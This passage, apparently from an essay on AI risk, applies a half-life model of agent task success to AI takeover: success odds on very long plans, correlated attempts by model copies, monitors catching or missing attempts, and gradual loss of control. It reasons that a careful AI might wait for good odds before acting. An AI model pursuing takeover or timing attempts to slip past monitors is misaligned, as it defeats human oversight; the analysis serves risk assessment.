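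Automation and takeover also depend on different success rates. A business may need 99% reliability, but even a 1% chance of a successful takeover would be a serious danger. Under the half-life model, an agent with a 40-hour horizon has a 1% chance of completing a 266-hour task. With *k* = 0.6, it has the same chance on a 940-hour task. A hazard rate that falls with task length therefore delays dependable automation but makes unlikely successes on very long plans possible sooner. A short 99% horizon is not a reason to dismiss takeover risk, because that risk depends on tasks the agent would usually fail.

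Many attempts could turn a small chance of success into a large one, but attempts by copies of one model are not independent. A hundred independent attempts with a 1% chance each would produce at least one success 63% of the time. In METR's data, however, repeated attempts at the same task usually all succeed or all fail, so a hundred copies might get stuck at the same place.

Catching one attempt could also prevent later ones. If people shut down every copy after the first attempt they caught, a hundred attempts made one after another would be no more likely to produce a success than a single attempt. A system that planned carefully would then have a reason to wait until its odds were good, though a reckless or confused one might act early and fail, which would warn people. How much protection this offers depends on whether developers do more than block the attempts they catch. If they only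 block them, and 0.1% of attempts get past the monitors, the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent attempts gets through is again 63%.

This arithmetic covers only deliberate takeover attempts that people would want to stop. People could also lose control gradually, by handing AI one decision after another because it makes them well. In that case there would be no takeover attempt to detect, and greater reliability would speed up the process.
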